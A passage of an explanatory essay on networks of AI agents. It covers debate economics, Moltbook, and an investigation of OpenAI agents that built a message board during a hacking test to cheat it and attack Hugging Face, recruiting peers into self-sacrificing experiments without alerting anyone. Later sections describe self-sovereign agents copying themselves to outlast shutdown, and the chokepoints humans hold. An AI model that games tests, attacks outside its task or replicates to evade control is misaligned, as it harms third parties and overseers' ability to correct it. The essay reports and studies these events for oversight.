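where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An agent that reads the whole text is thus at least as well placed as one that reads a colleague's notes, provided it makes good use of what it reads. Models often don't when a text is long or full of distractions, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up there.

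An audit of nine studies supports this. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the agent could answer several times and take a vote. In one of the studies, across 14 pairings of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over five independent answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. Comparing the debate only with the single answer would wrongly credit discussion with a gain that came from having five answers, when discussion actually reduced that gain.

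A debate can lower accuracy because agents persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a wrong agent corrects itself during a round, and b the chance that a right agent changes to a wrong answer. After one round, the share changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

Suppose that in a round of discussion, each wrong agent has a chance a = 0.3 of switching to the right answer, and each right agent has a chance b = 0.1 of switching to a wrong one. A group that starts 60% right then improves to 66%, but a group that starts 90% right falls to 84%. Further rounds move both groups towards a / (a + b), which is 75%. The real chances surely depend on how many others disagree, which this model ignores, but it gives a plausible reason why discussion helps weak agents and often doesn't help strong ones.

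Debate gets expensive quickly too. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and read all the others' latest messages each time. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, the tokens would pay for

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the share of tokens in each answer that the agent writes rather than reads. With r at 0.5, a two-round debate costs as much as 20 answers for five agents and 1,325 answers for fifty. Ten times as many agents cost about 66 times as much. Large groups can avoid this by having each agent talk to only a few others, but then information takes longer to spread. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports the same general pattern from earlier research on software teams, in which gains levelled off or reversed as agents were duplicating work and spending more on coordination.

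### When agents know different things

Nearly all of these tests gave every agent the same information or let one agent collect it. In a network of firms, each agent may hold information that the others lack. Suppose three companies must decide whether to open a shared warehouse, and the right answer is yes only if an odd number of them expect higher sales. Each company's agent knows only its own forecast. If every forecast is equally likely to go either way, one agent, or two that combine what they know, can do no better than guess, but all three together can be certain of the right answer.

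Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the abstract form of this puzzle to show that communication can add information only when the agents' separate knowledge contains something relevant that their common knowledge doesn't. Tran and Kiela's inequality is not an objection here, because no single agent can read everything.

However, agents can have all the necessary facts between them and still fail to put them together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents on a task that split the evidence among them, so that they could find the best of four options only by pooling it. The debating agents did worse than random guessing. This is one experiment by one researcher with one freely available model, and stronger models might share their evidence better.

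Tomašev and colleagues suggest that patchwork AGI can be recognised when a network routinely solves tasks, across a wide range of subjects, that no member can solve alone. The gains in financial analysis don't meet this standard, because the single agent already did some of the work successfully and the benefit was confined to one kind of task. A fair test would also compare the network with the best available agent, giving both the same tools, records and computing budget. That is easy to arrange in a laboratory but often hard between companies, because a wholesaler won't open its accounts to a customer's agent. A network could then do things that no single agent can, even if all its agents were equally capable, because no one agent would have permission to see all the records.

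## What have large numbers of agents done when they could reach one another?

The largest laboratory group described so far had 200 members, and researchers decided what each member could see and gain. In 2026, much larger numbers of agents came into contact elsewhere. More than 100,000 posted on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January. In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep apart, when they found a way to exchange messages. Moltbook's agents mostly talked, while OpenAI's divided up work, took assignments from coordinators and sometimes gave up their own chance of success to help the others.

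### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Its members write posts in communities devoted to a topic, comment on other posts and vote them up or down. People can read everything, but only agents are supposed to write. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by a Brazilian magazine, describes how an agent gets in:

1. A person tells her agent to read a file of instructions.
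2. The agent registers and receives an access key, along with a link for its owner.
3. The owner claims the account by confirming an email address and publishing a code on X.
4. To post, the agent's software sends a title, a text and the name of a community. The site may first set a puzzle that is meant to prove the sender is a machine.

The instructions advise agents to return every 30 minutes to check notifications, read the feed and vote. So an agent can stay active without a new command for each post, though its owner may have chosen its personality, aims and topics.

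Within weeks Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Nothing prevented an owner from registering thousands of accounts with a short script. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only the agents that had posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October, which came to 184,909. The paper gives this as 12% of registered accounts, but it divides eight months of activity by an early total. Exame found 2.92 million registered accounts on 1 October, which lowers the share to about 6%. Only 214,000 of those accounts had a verified owner.

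Even 184,909 is far more than the number of agents active at any one time. The number posting or commenting in a week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than nine-tenths. By October, only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day.

### Four million posts

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 33,324 communities. In several ways the agents behaved like people on similar sites. Most posts got little attention, while a few drew enormous discussions. Interest also faded at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post receiving comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post.

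These similarities are weaker evidence of social life than they appear. A feed that ranks posts by votes shows popular posts to more readers, who then make them even more popular, whether the readers are people or programs.

A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing, and rejected all of them. Conversations on Moltbook were also shallow. In discussions of 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments long, and larger discussions had more chains but hardly any longer ones. Bots had flooded fewer than 1% of the posts with spam, which made up about half of all stored comments, and the analysis excludes those posts.

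Other studies disagree about whether this counts as a society. *Agents in the Wild* reports that agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within five days, but calls their interaction "structurally hollow". *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the posting was social at all or an "as-if performance". *MoltNet* (2026) is more positive about the agents' social behaviour. It followed 148,000 agents in the first month and found that they responded strongly to votes, adopted each community's norms and enforced those norms on others. However, they had little real dialogue and often strayed from the personalities declared in their profiles.

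That is roughly what one would expect from the naming experiments. Agents can come to write alike through imitation and reward, even when they have nothing to communicate to one another.

### How much did people write?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. If owners had told their agents to write these posts, the posts would be evidence about the owners rather than the agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to separate posts that owners had prompted from posts that agents wrote on their own.

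An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner keeps stepping in. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour and 11 hours have the same average but give about 1.2. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

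Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six widely noticed episodes, and none had clearly started with an autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement. The site's design had encouraged the fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

The percentages are uncertain because an agent can post irregularly without human involvement. Its computer may be switched off at night, or it may post only when it finds something relevant. An agent that posts every four hours for 20 intervals and then goes silent for 44 hours scores well above 1 because of that single gap, even if nobody intervened. Li also found no relationship between timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and the owners' profiles.

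Li's main support for the method comes from a 44-hour outage after Moltbook's security breach. Every agent then needed its owner to log it back in. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners. It doesn't show that those owners wrote the posts, since someone who checks an agent every day may still let it choose its own words.

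Some fakery is better established. The exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and a researcher found that several famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data, often within a second of one another, until the site intervened. In *Moltbook*, an account of the first weekend, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten already suspected "direct human puppeteering" of one prominent agent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how much came from people, which is probably right for most posts, but the most dramatic posts are the worst evidence of what agents do unprompted.

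### Moltbook after the launch

Meta bought the site in March (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*) and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised an "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Such a directory is closer to the discovery services described earlier than to a forum.

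The forum kept running but became more technical and less varied. In the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, references to Crustafarianism had fallen from 16.7% to 0.7%, while posts about the engineering of agents had risen from 15.7% to 27.6%. Some of the most popular titles in September were about tool requests that stay in a queue after losing their authorisation. The site had nearly three million registered agents, but ten accounts had written 52% of the recent sample, compared with 6% at the height of the excitement. Four-fifths of the posts were in one general community.

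### Test answers on a German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing another group of agents on questions that required looking up official statistics. Each agent had to answer five or six versions of a question, with pauses in between. Agents discovered that they could write on a few small, public German wikis. Without being told to cooperate, those that were further along began leaving their questions and answers there for agents that were behind.

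De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames that took part. A typical username was active for about two hours. Agents remembered nothing from earlier runs, so only the wiki pages carried information from one group to the next. The agents still settled on shared ways of writing things. For example, they wrote the fourth round of a test as "R4" or "#4", usually following whichever the page already used.

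For any such pair of forms, the chance that an agent would write the first one was close to

P = a + (1 − a − b) × s

where s is the first form's share of the examples on the page, a is the chance of writing it when the page shows only the second form, and b is the chance of the reverse. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, so a is 0.05. If b is 0.04 and four-fifths of the examples on a page are "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with a chance of 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%.

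Similar rules explain where agents wrote and what they called themselves. When agents added to a page that was new to them, 89% of the time that page was in the last 100 lines of the list of recent edits. They built their usernames from a few common pieces, such as "Agent", "Research" and "Scout", and used each piece about as often as it had recently appeared. The agents never built an index to help one another find things, though they could have, and 88% of the wiki's pages had no links leading to them.

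The study is a useful warning against inferring too much planning from order. A crowd that copies what is in front of it can look organised, and whoever writes first can steer it. But copying explains only how the agents wrote, not why an agent that had finished a question spent time leaving the answer for others.

### How the July message board grew

A few weeks later, agents at OpenAI built something much harder to explain as copying. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the agents' messages and records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

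From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own task and a limited budget, and some could run for several days. In each task, the agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. The agents that looked for other options usually had impossible tasks. Some of them found one another, which resulted in a message board that they used to cheat on the test and to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

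On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted the first message, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI unintentionally contributed to this growth by starting more agents on 10 and 11 July.

Other agents had set up a message board about five hours before this one, but it was used much less. Agents had also used a message board in late June, but OpenAI erased its contents on 6 July when it moved to a fresh copy of the software. Within two days, new agents had started using one again. They had no notes from the earlier group, so either the models had a strong tendency to seek out other agents or the situation pushed them to do so.

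Excluding files, more than half of the messages that the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% were purely for coordination, but these did a lot to organise the rest.

### Coordinators, recruiters and rules

Ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and unfinished projects. The newcomer complained in its reasoning about "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning jobs. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

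Nobody had given it this authority. It probably had influence because it had the founder's notes, enough budget to finish projects and a ready list of tasks. But other agents gave out roughly 90% of the assignments, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face.

Some of its assignments created recruiters, long-running agents whose job was to find other agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. The investigators call such experiments "self-risking experiments".

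The agents also needed rules for the files and tools they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and "owner" for the agent in charge. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the team had agreed that only one agent should make changes. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

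A veto could also protect outsiders. One agent asked the board about emailing a researcher to request access to some data. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But such restraint was rare. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but more than 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in. The investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a person.

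Other conventions took longer to catch on. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a place on the board for messages addressed to it, but no other agent used it. Five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too crowded. It explained the idea to the others, and by the next day some had begun to copy it. Agents eventually sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

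On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents started signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. In effect, they had added an identity service to their message service. It was weak, because a signature showed only that two messages came from the same agent, and at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

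### Why agents took risks for the group

Helping often made sense for the group even when it was bad for the helper. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and running an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group would gain three passes and lose 0.02. An agent that pursued only its own score would still refuse, so the benefit to the group can't fully explain why agents helped.

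Many volunteers had little to lose because their tasks were impossible, they had nearly used up their budgets, or they thought an earlier mistake had already disqualified them. Recruiters used this to persuade them. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but it went ahead out of fairness and to benefit the others.

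Agents did sometimes refuse. The agent that first proposed a popular kind of experiment prepared a more ambitious version for the end of its own run, but cancelled it after estimating that it had more than a 10% chance of spoiling the agent's result and less than a 5% chance of helping.

Training may explain the rest. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One agent wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." The agents also wrote many times in their reasoning that something would help their "peers", and the investigators saw little sign of agents simply living off the work of others. The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training. These agents had strong reasons to treat the group's success as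 their own, so their behaviour does not show that agents in general are loyal to one another.

### Where coordination failed

The rules worked only if agents followed them and had time to respond. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody did, so the agent went ahead. Another put a HOLD on some shared work and found that somebody had changed it anyway. It suspected that whoever had done this was reckless or malicious.

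The group was also too quick to see patterns. After some unexplained restarts, one agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come and told a team to prepare. The prediction failed, and other agents soon rejected it. The group learned faster in another case, when an agent volunteered for an experiment that might end its own run and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

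The agents' most wasteful mistake was trying to defeat a check that, as the investigators understand it, OpenAI did not use. Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed the test. But they believed that a second check would read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so hundreds of agents spent days on elaborate projects to defeat it. The belief came from their reading of a paper about the test, and exchanging messages did not correct it because the agents did not know exactly how OpenAI would score their tasks.

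At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process stopped them, but don't know why. The board then became much quieter, even before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How far the evidence reaches

The investigators believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is plausible because some experiments could benefit only other agents, after the experimenter's own run had ended. But nobody tested a single agent with the combined budget of 1,200 agents, so this is not the fair comparison described in the previous section.

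The case also comes from one developer. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them faced the same test and shared an interest in finding a general way to cheat it. They worked on computers and software that people had built and paid for.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information and removed some technical details, but the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. The model made errors, and the investigators worry that it may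 have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The agents' messages support the rough outline of events well, but explanations of why a particular agent did something are less certain.

### Why one network talked and the other worked

| | Moltbook | German wikis | July message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | Thousands of owners | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Active agents | 184,909 over eight months | 1,201 usernames | About 1,200 |
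| What they had in common | A website | The same sets of questions | A test with many impossible tasks |
| How long they worked | Repeated short visits | About two hours | Up to several days |
| What they produced | Posts, votes and community norms | Shared answers and copied wording | Joint projects, coordinators and rules |

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's agents shared a problem and could reuse one another's solutions. If one of them found a general way to cheat, all the others could benefit. On Moltbook, a clever comment about consciousness didn't help other agents with their tasks, and they lost nothing by ignoring it. In Zhang and Shang's small artificial worlds, agents made far more transfers when energy determined whether they could continue, which fits this explanation.

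Time was probably important as well. An agent that visits a forum every half hour or every four hours can reply to a post but will struggle to negotiate over a shared file. The wikis help separate the two factors. Agents there had tasks in common, which was apparently enough to get them to share answers, but each was active for only a couple of hours, and they never built even an index. On the July board, some agents lasted long enough to take over a project, hand out parts of it and collect the results.

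Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, arguing that nobody has yet built a society of AI agents. In a society as they define it, each member pursues its own objective even when it conflicts with the group's, whereas the members of a "coordinated hive-mind" exist to serve a collective goal. A society also needs common rules, agents that make their own decisions, and a large population that keeps interacting.

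Moltbook had rules, many accounts and many owners with different purposes, but it is unclear how many of its agents made their own decisions or kept up any relationship. On the July board, each agent had its own task to pass, as in a society, yet many gave it up when a coordinator asked them to. Since nearly all of them ran on the same model, they may have treated one another almost as copies of themselves. Agents working for competing firms would have more reason to hide discoveries, ignore a HOLD or send a rival on a pointless experiment.

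These explanations are hard to tell apart because the networks differed in many ways. The July agents may also have been more capable than those on Moltbook in January. An experiment could separate some of the causes by giving long-running agents a common problem but different owners, some of whom would profit if the others failed.

### Which grade each one reached

Moltbook reached a weak form of common use. Agents belonging to thousands of different people relied on one service run by humans, and when it went offline none of them could post. But little depended on Moltbook, since an agent could still do its owner's shopping without it. An outage would matter more if agents began to find business partners through Meta's directory. Agents also enforced norms in their communities, which is a small step towards self-organisation, though it is unclear how much their owners contributed.

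The July board showed self-organisation on a small scale, but it did not reach common use, because all its agents belonged to one developer. Hundreds of agents relied on the board, the mailboxes and the rules for shared files, none of which a person had designed or requested. The board also outlasted the agents that started it. A later group rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. OpenAI collected the messages on 20 July, a week after the attack.

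None of the three networks came close to maintaining itself. The wiki's moderator deleted almost everything the agents wrote there, typically about 15 days after they wrote it. OpenAI's agents could replace a missing file or coordinator, but they depended on OpenAI for the computers they ran on and for every new agent.

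## What would a shared layer still need from people?

To maintain itself without human work, a shared layer would have to make and install its own replacement processors, which was far beyond the OpenAI agents on the July message board. It would also have to obtain electricity, buildings, repairs, money, legal standing and new models. A data centre that lost its power supply would stop once its batteries and generator fuel ran out, while one that could get no new chips might keep running for years.

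### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. In April 2026 the agency expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its World Energy Outlook, published in November, put the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

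AI can already help run a grid, for instance by monitoring transformers for early signs of failure. But people still build the power stations and put up the lines, and this is slow work. Renewable power plants take one to five years to build, and transmission projects can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

Some companies avoid the wait by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that a data centre doing this reliably needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a 100-megawatt site would need 130 to 170 megawatts of generators. The site would then depend on gas suppliers, mechanics and turbine makers instead of the grid. Turbines are also hard to get, since orders for them rose by 70% in 2025.

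### Chips, buildings and repairs

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Both are scarce, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Investors put $565 billion into data centres in 2025 and the shortages remained, so an AI agent with plenty of money couldn't quickly get more chips either.

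Chip factories are highly automated, but people design, build and repair their equipment, and others mine the metals and purify the chemicals. Because technology recycles its materials poorly, as Haff observed, the mining would have to continue for as long as the layer did. The layer could maintain itself only if machines did every job in this chain, since even one undone job would eventually make it fail.

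Running a finished data centre takes few people. Oracle representatives have said that the AI campus in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) cites a newspaper's figure of about 100 people to run it. The first six of its eight buildings have a capacity of 618 megawatts. If the other two are similar, a staff of 100 would mean about one worker for every 8 megawatts. At that ratio, about 15,000 people could run all the world's data centres, which have a combined capacity of 120 gigawatts, though older and smaller sites surely need more staff per megawatt. This leaves few people who could put pressure on the layer by refusing to work in a data centre.

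Without those workers, a data centre would decay unevenly. Suppose a site has 10,000 processors and 5% of them fail each year. With no repairs, it would still have 9,500 working processors after one year and about 7,700 after five. But a broken cooling pump or transformer could stop all of them within hours. Robots may well learn to swap servers in standard racks, because the job is repetitive. Finding a leak behind a wall is much harder to automate, because each leak is different.

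### New models, money and legal standing

Of the layer's needs, software is the one agents come closest to meeting. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic project in which agents, with little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates other programs into processor instructions. Training a new model also takes large amounts of computing, so to train a successor, agents would need the same chips and electricity as everybody else. They could postpone this for a while, since an old model keeps working until the services around it change too much.

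Data centres have become so expensive that technology companies also need money from lenders and investors to build them. According to the IEA, the pace of construction will therefore depend on the returns investors expect. An AI agent can hold its own money in a cryptocurrency wallet, because controlling a wallet requires only its secret key. But the agent would have to earn a great deal to replace the investors.

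Legal standing is harder to get. Qu and colleagues explain that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent actor and usually hold its developers or operators liable. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Without legal standing, an agent can't sue a supplier that takes its money and delivers nothing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes getting round this by giving agents identities independent of any human operator and having them make agreements through programs on a blockchain. Such a program can release a payment when a condition is met, but it can't make a builder come back to fix a roof.

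### From a sponsored agent to one that pays for itself

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a long-running AI system that obtains and spends whatever it needs to keep itself going. It must also plan and act through digital services without continuing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there:

1. An operator supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money, and can stop it by closing the program.
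2. The agent controls its own funds and earns at least as much as it costs to run. It still runs on one host or account, so whoever controls that can shut it down.
3. The agent rents other machines and starts copies of itself, so that closing one copy doesn't end the line.
4. The copies also revise their own strategies, tools and code when markets or platforms change, and test each revision before using it.

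No agent has fully reached the fourth level. Long jobs are a problem because a small early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Agents that change their own instructions may lose abilities. There is also little evidence on whether agents make a profit, since tests rarely measure both what they earn and what they cost. Several agents already have their own wallets, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account. But most of them depend on a single source of income, typically a novelty cryptocurrency, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

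Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", so it wouldn't prevent such agents altogether. That may be right about a single persistent agent. But a shared layer depends on prevalence, because a few agents running undetected on rented machines couldn't sustain the services that everyone else's agents rely on.

Even an agent at the fourth level would depend on people. It would no longer need its maker, but it would rent computers from companies that employ technicians. It could also hire people directly through platforms such as RentaHuman, where agents pay for physical tasks. If it hired an electrician to replace a transformer, it would arrange the repair itself, but a person would still do the work. Individual agents could therefore become self-sovereign even if the layer had made no progress towards maintaining itself.

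### A month's accounts

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income, E[R], satisfies

E[R] ≥ C(models) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(fees) + C(failures)

where each C is a cost over the same period. Suppose an agent does small writing and data jobs that each pay $20 if the customer accepts the result. An attempt takes two hours, so the agent can make 360 attempts in a 30-day month. We assume that the model costs $1 an hour, roughly the lowest figure that Qu and colleagues mention, which the developer MiniMax reported for its M2.5 model. Hosting, tools and fees add $80 a month. What the agent earns then depends on how much of its work customers accept.

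| Share of jobs accepted | Income | Model cost, accepted work | Model cost, failed work | Hosting, tools and fees | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $180 | $18 | $702 | $80 | −$620 |
| 10% | $720 | $72 | $648 | $80 | −$80 |
| 20% | $1,440 | $144 | $576 | $80 | +$640 |

The agent breaks even when customers accept 800 / (360 × 20), or about 11%, of its jobs. At a 10% acceptance rate, halving the cost of hosting, tools and fees would still leave a loss of $40. Halving the price of the model would instead produce a profit of $280, and doubling the acceptance rate would produce a profit of $640. The acceptance rate therefore determines whether this agent survives, mainly because failed work costs as much as good work and earns nothing.

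The 2.5% in the table is the success rate that Qu and colleagues cite from the Remote Labor Index, which tested agents on complete freelance projects. The figure dates from 2025, and the projects, such as architectural design, are harder than these jobs, so current agents would probably do better on small tasks.

But a high acceptance rate would attract competitors. At a 20% acceptance rate, the agent could lower its price to about $11 a job without losing money, and so could anyone else who ran the same model. If thousands of competitors cut their prices, little profit would be left. An agent with savings could wait for prices to rise, since it pays for its model only when it takes on work.

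Reports from real trials are too limited to settle the matter. Qu and colleagues cite one in which the developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or a little under 10 cents a post. They don't give the agent's costs. Running a $1-an-hour model all week would have cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. One good week also doesn't show that the business would last, particularly if the site that pays for the posts can change its terms.

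Profit matters for the third level too, because copies cost money. Qu and colleagues expect a line of copies to persist if new ones start faster than providers close old ones. Suppose each copy makes $640 a month and starting another costs $800, including the unpaid time it takes to win customers. A copy that runs for 30 days pays for only 0.8 of a successor, so the line dies out, while one that runs for 60 days pays for 1.6 and the line grows. Providers could end the line without finding every copy if they closed copies quickly enough. Evaluators have found that agents in controlled settings can carry out many of the steps of copying themselves to new machines, but this is harder when providers are trying to stop them.

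### Where people could cut off supplies

People have leverage over the layer at chokepoints, which are services or supplies that it can't do without and that few parties control. The amount of leverage depends on how soon a loss would affect the layer and how easily the service or supply could be replaced.

Chips have few substitutes, but withholding them works slowly. If a government stopped deliveries of memory or packaged processors, it would limit the data centres that could be built next year, but existing ones would keep running. Withholding chips can therefore slow growth but is nearly useless in an emergency.

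People who control the grid can limit growth by refusing new connections, and can stop a site almost at once by disconnecting it, unless it has its own generators. According to Kern, a Texas law, Senate Bill 6, already requires large users that apply for a connection to accept being cut off in an emergency. But cutting a data centre's power affects everything it runs, which may include a hospital's records as well as a fraudulent agent.

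A cloud company can close a single customer's account within minutes, but an agent with money can open another one elsewhere. So cloud accounts are a strong chokepoint only if the main providers act together, or if one of them supplies something the others don't.

Payment looks like the weakest chokepoint because, as Qu and colleagues point out, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. But the issuer of a token such as USDC can freeze it, and an agent can spend cryptocurrency only where sellers accept it. Some providers of models and computing already accept it. If regulators banned this, the agent could keep its money and still have no way to pay for a server.

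### Texas stops connecting data centres

Texas used one of these chokepoints in August 2026. By then, large users had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres. That was more than five times the record demand of 91 gigawatts set on 22 July, as Casper (2026) reported in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to stop approving data-centre connections until they had audited the applicants. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), each project had to disclose its finances, owners, power and water use, and what it was doing to protect its neighbours.

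The threat of losing a connection seems to have persuaded operators to cooperate. Only 28 of 377 data-centre firms had answered an earlier state survey on power and water use, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93% of 465 projects had responded to the audit by 5 November. The two requests were different, so the comparison is rough. Within a week of the order, operators including Skybox Datacenters and Mara had also committed to the governor's standards, according to Patel (2026) in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*.

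National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the pause may not have applied to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory or to sites that generated all their own power. The pause therefore gave companies a reason to leave the grid, which would make their data centres harder to cut off later.

The state also struggled to enforce and maintain the halt. On 21 September Abbott extended it to environmental permits, but campaigners found that the environmental agency was still clearing some of them. The agency said it had suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. It returned to normal reviews in mid-November, although ERCOT did not plan to report its findings until 10 December. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Abbott had meanwhile lost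 re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to stop the projects again until lawmakers wrote stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The pause probably stopped much less than 474 gigawatts of construction. The head of the utility commission had said in June that much of this demand would never arrive, and applicants may ask for power in several places before choosing one. Abbott's order was also about household bills, water and grid reliability, and it treated AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage alike. Texas is good evidence that a government can delay the layer's growth and get information from its builders, but much weaker evidence that a government would switch off data centres people were already using.

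### The price of cutting off the layer

Texas could pause new connections with fairly little disruption because nobody yet relied on the data centres that were waiting for them. But Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's demand forecast and its assessment of the grid's reliability. Lenders also had to allow for a delay of unknown length.

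Closing a working site would cause larger losses. Oracle representatives have said that Abilene will receive about $30 million a year from its campus, even after a tax reduction, and the city's sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than in the same period a year earlier. Rents there have risen by nearly 50%, so some tenants might welcome a closure. But the city council would have to replace the lost revenue, and firms far from Texas would lose computing that they use every day.

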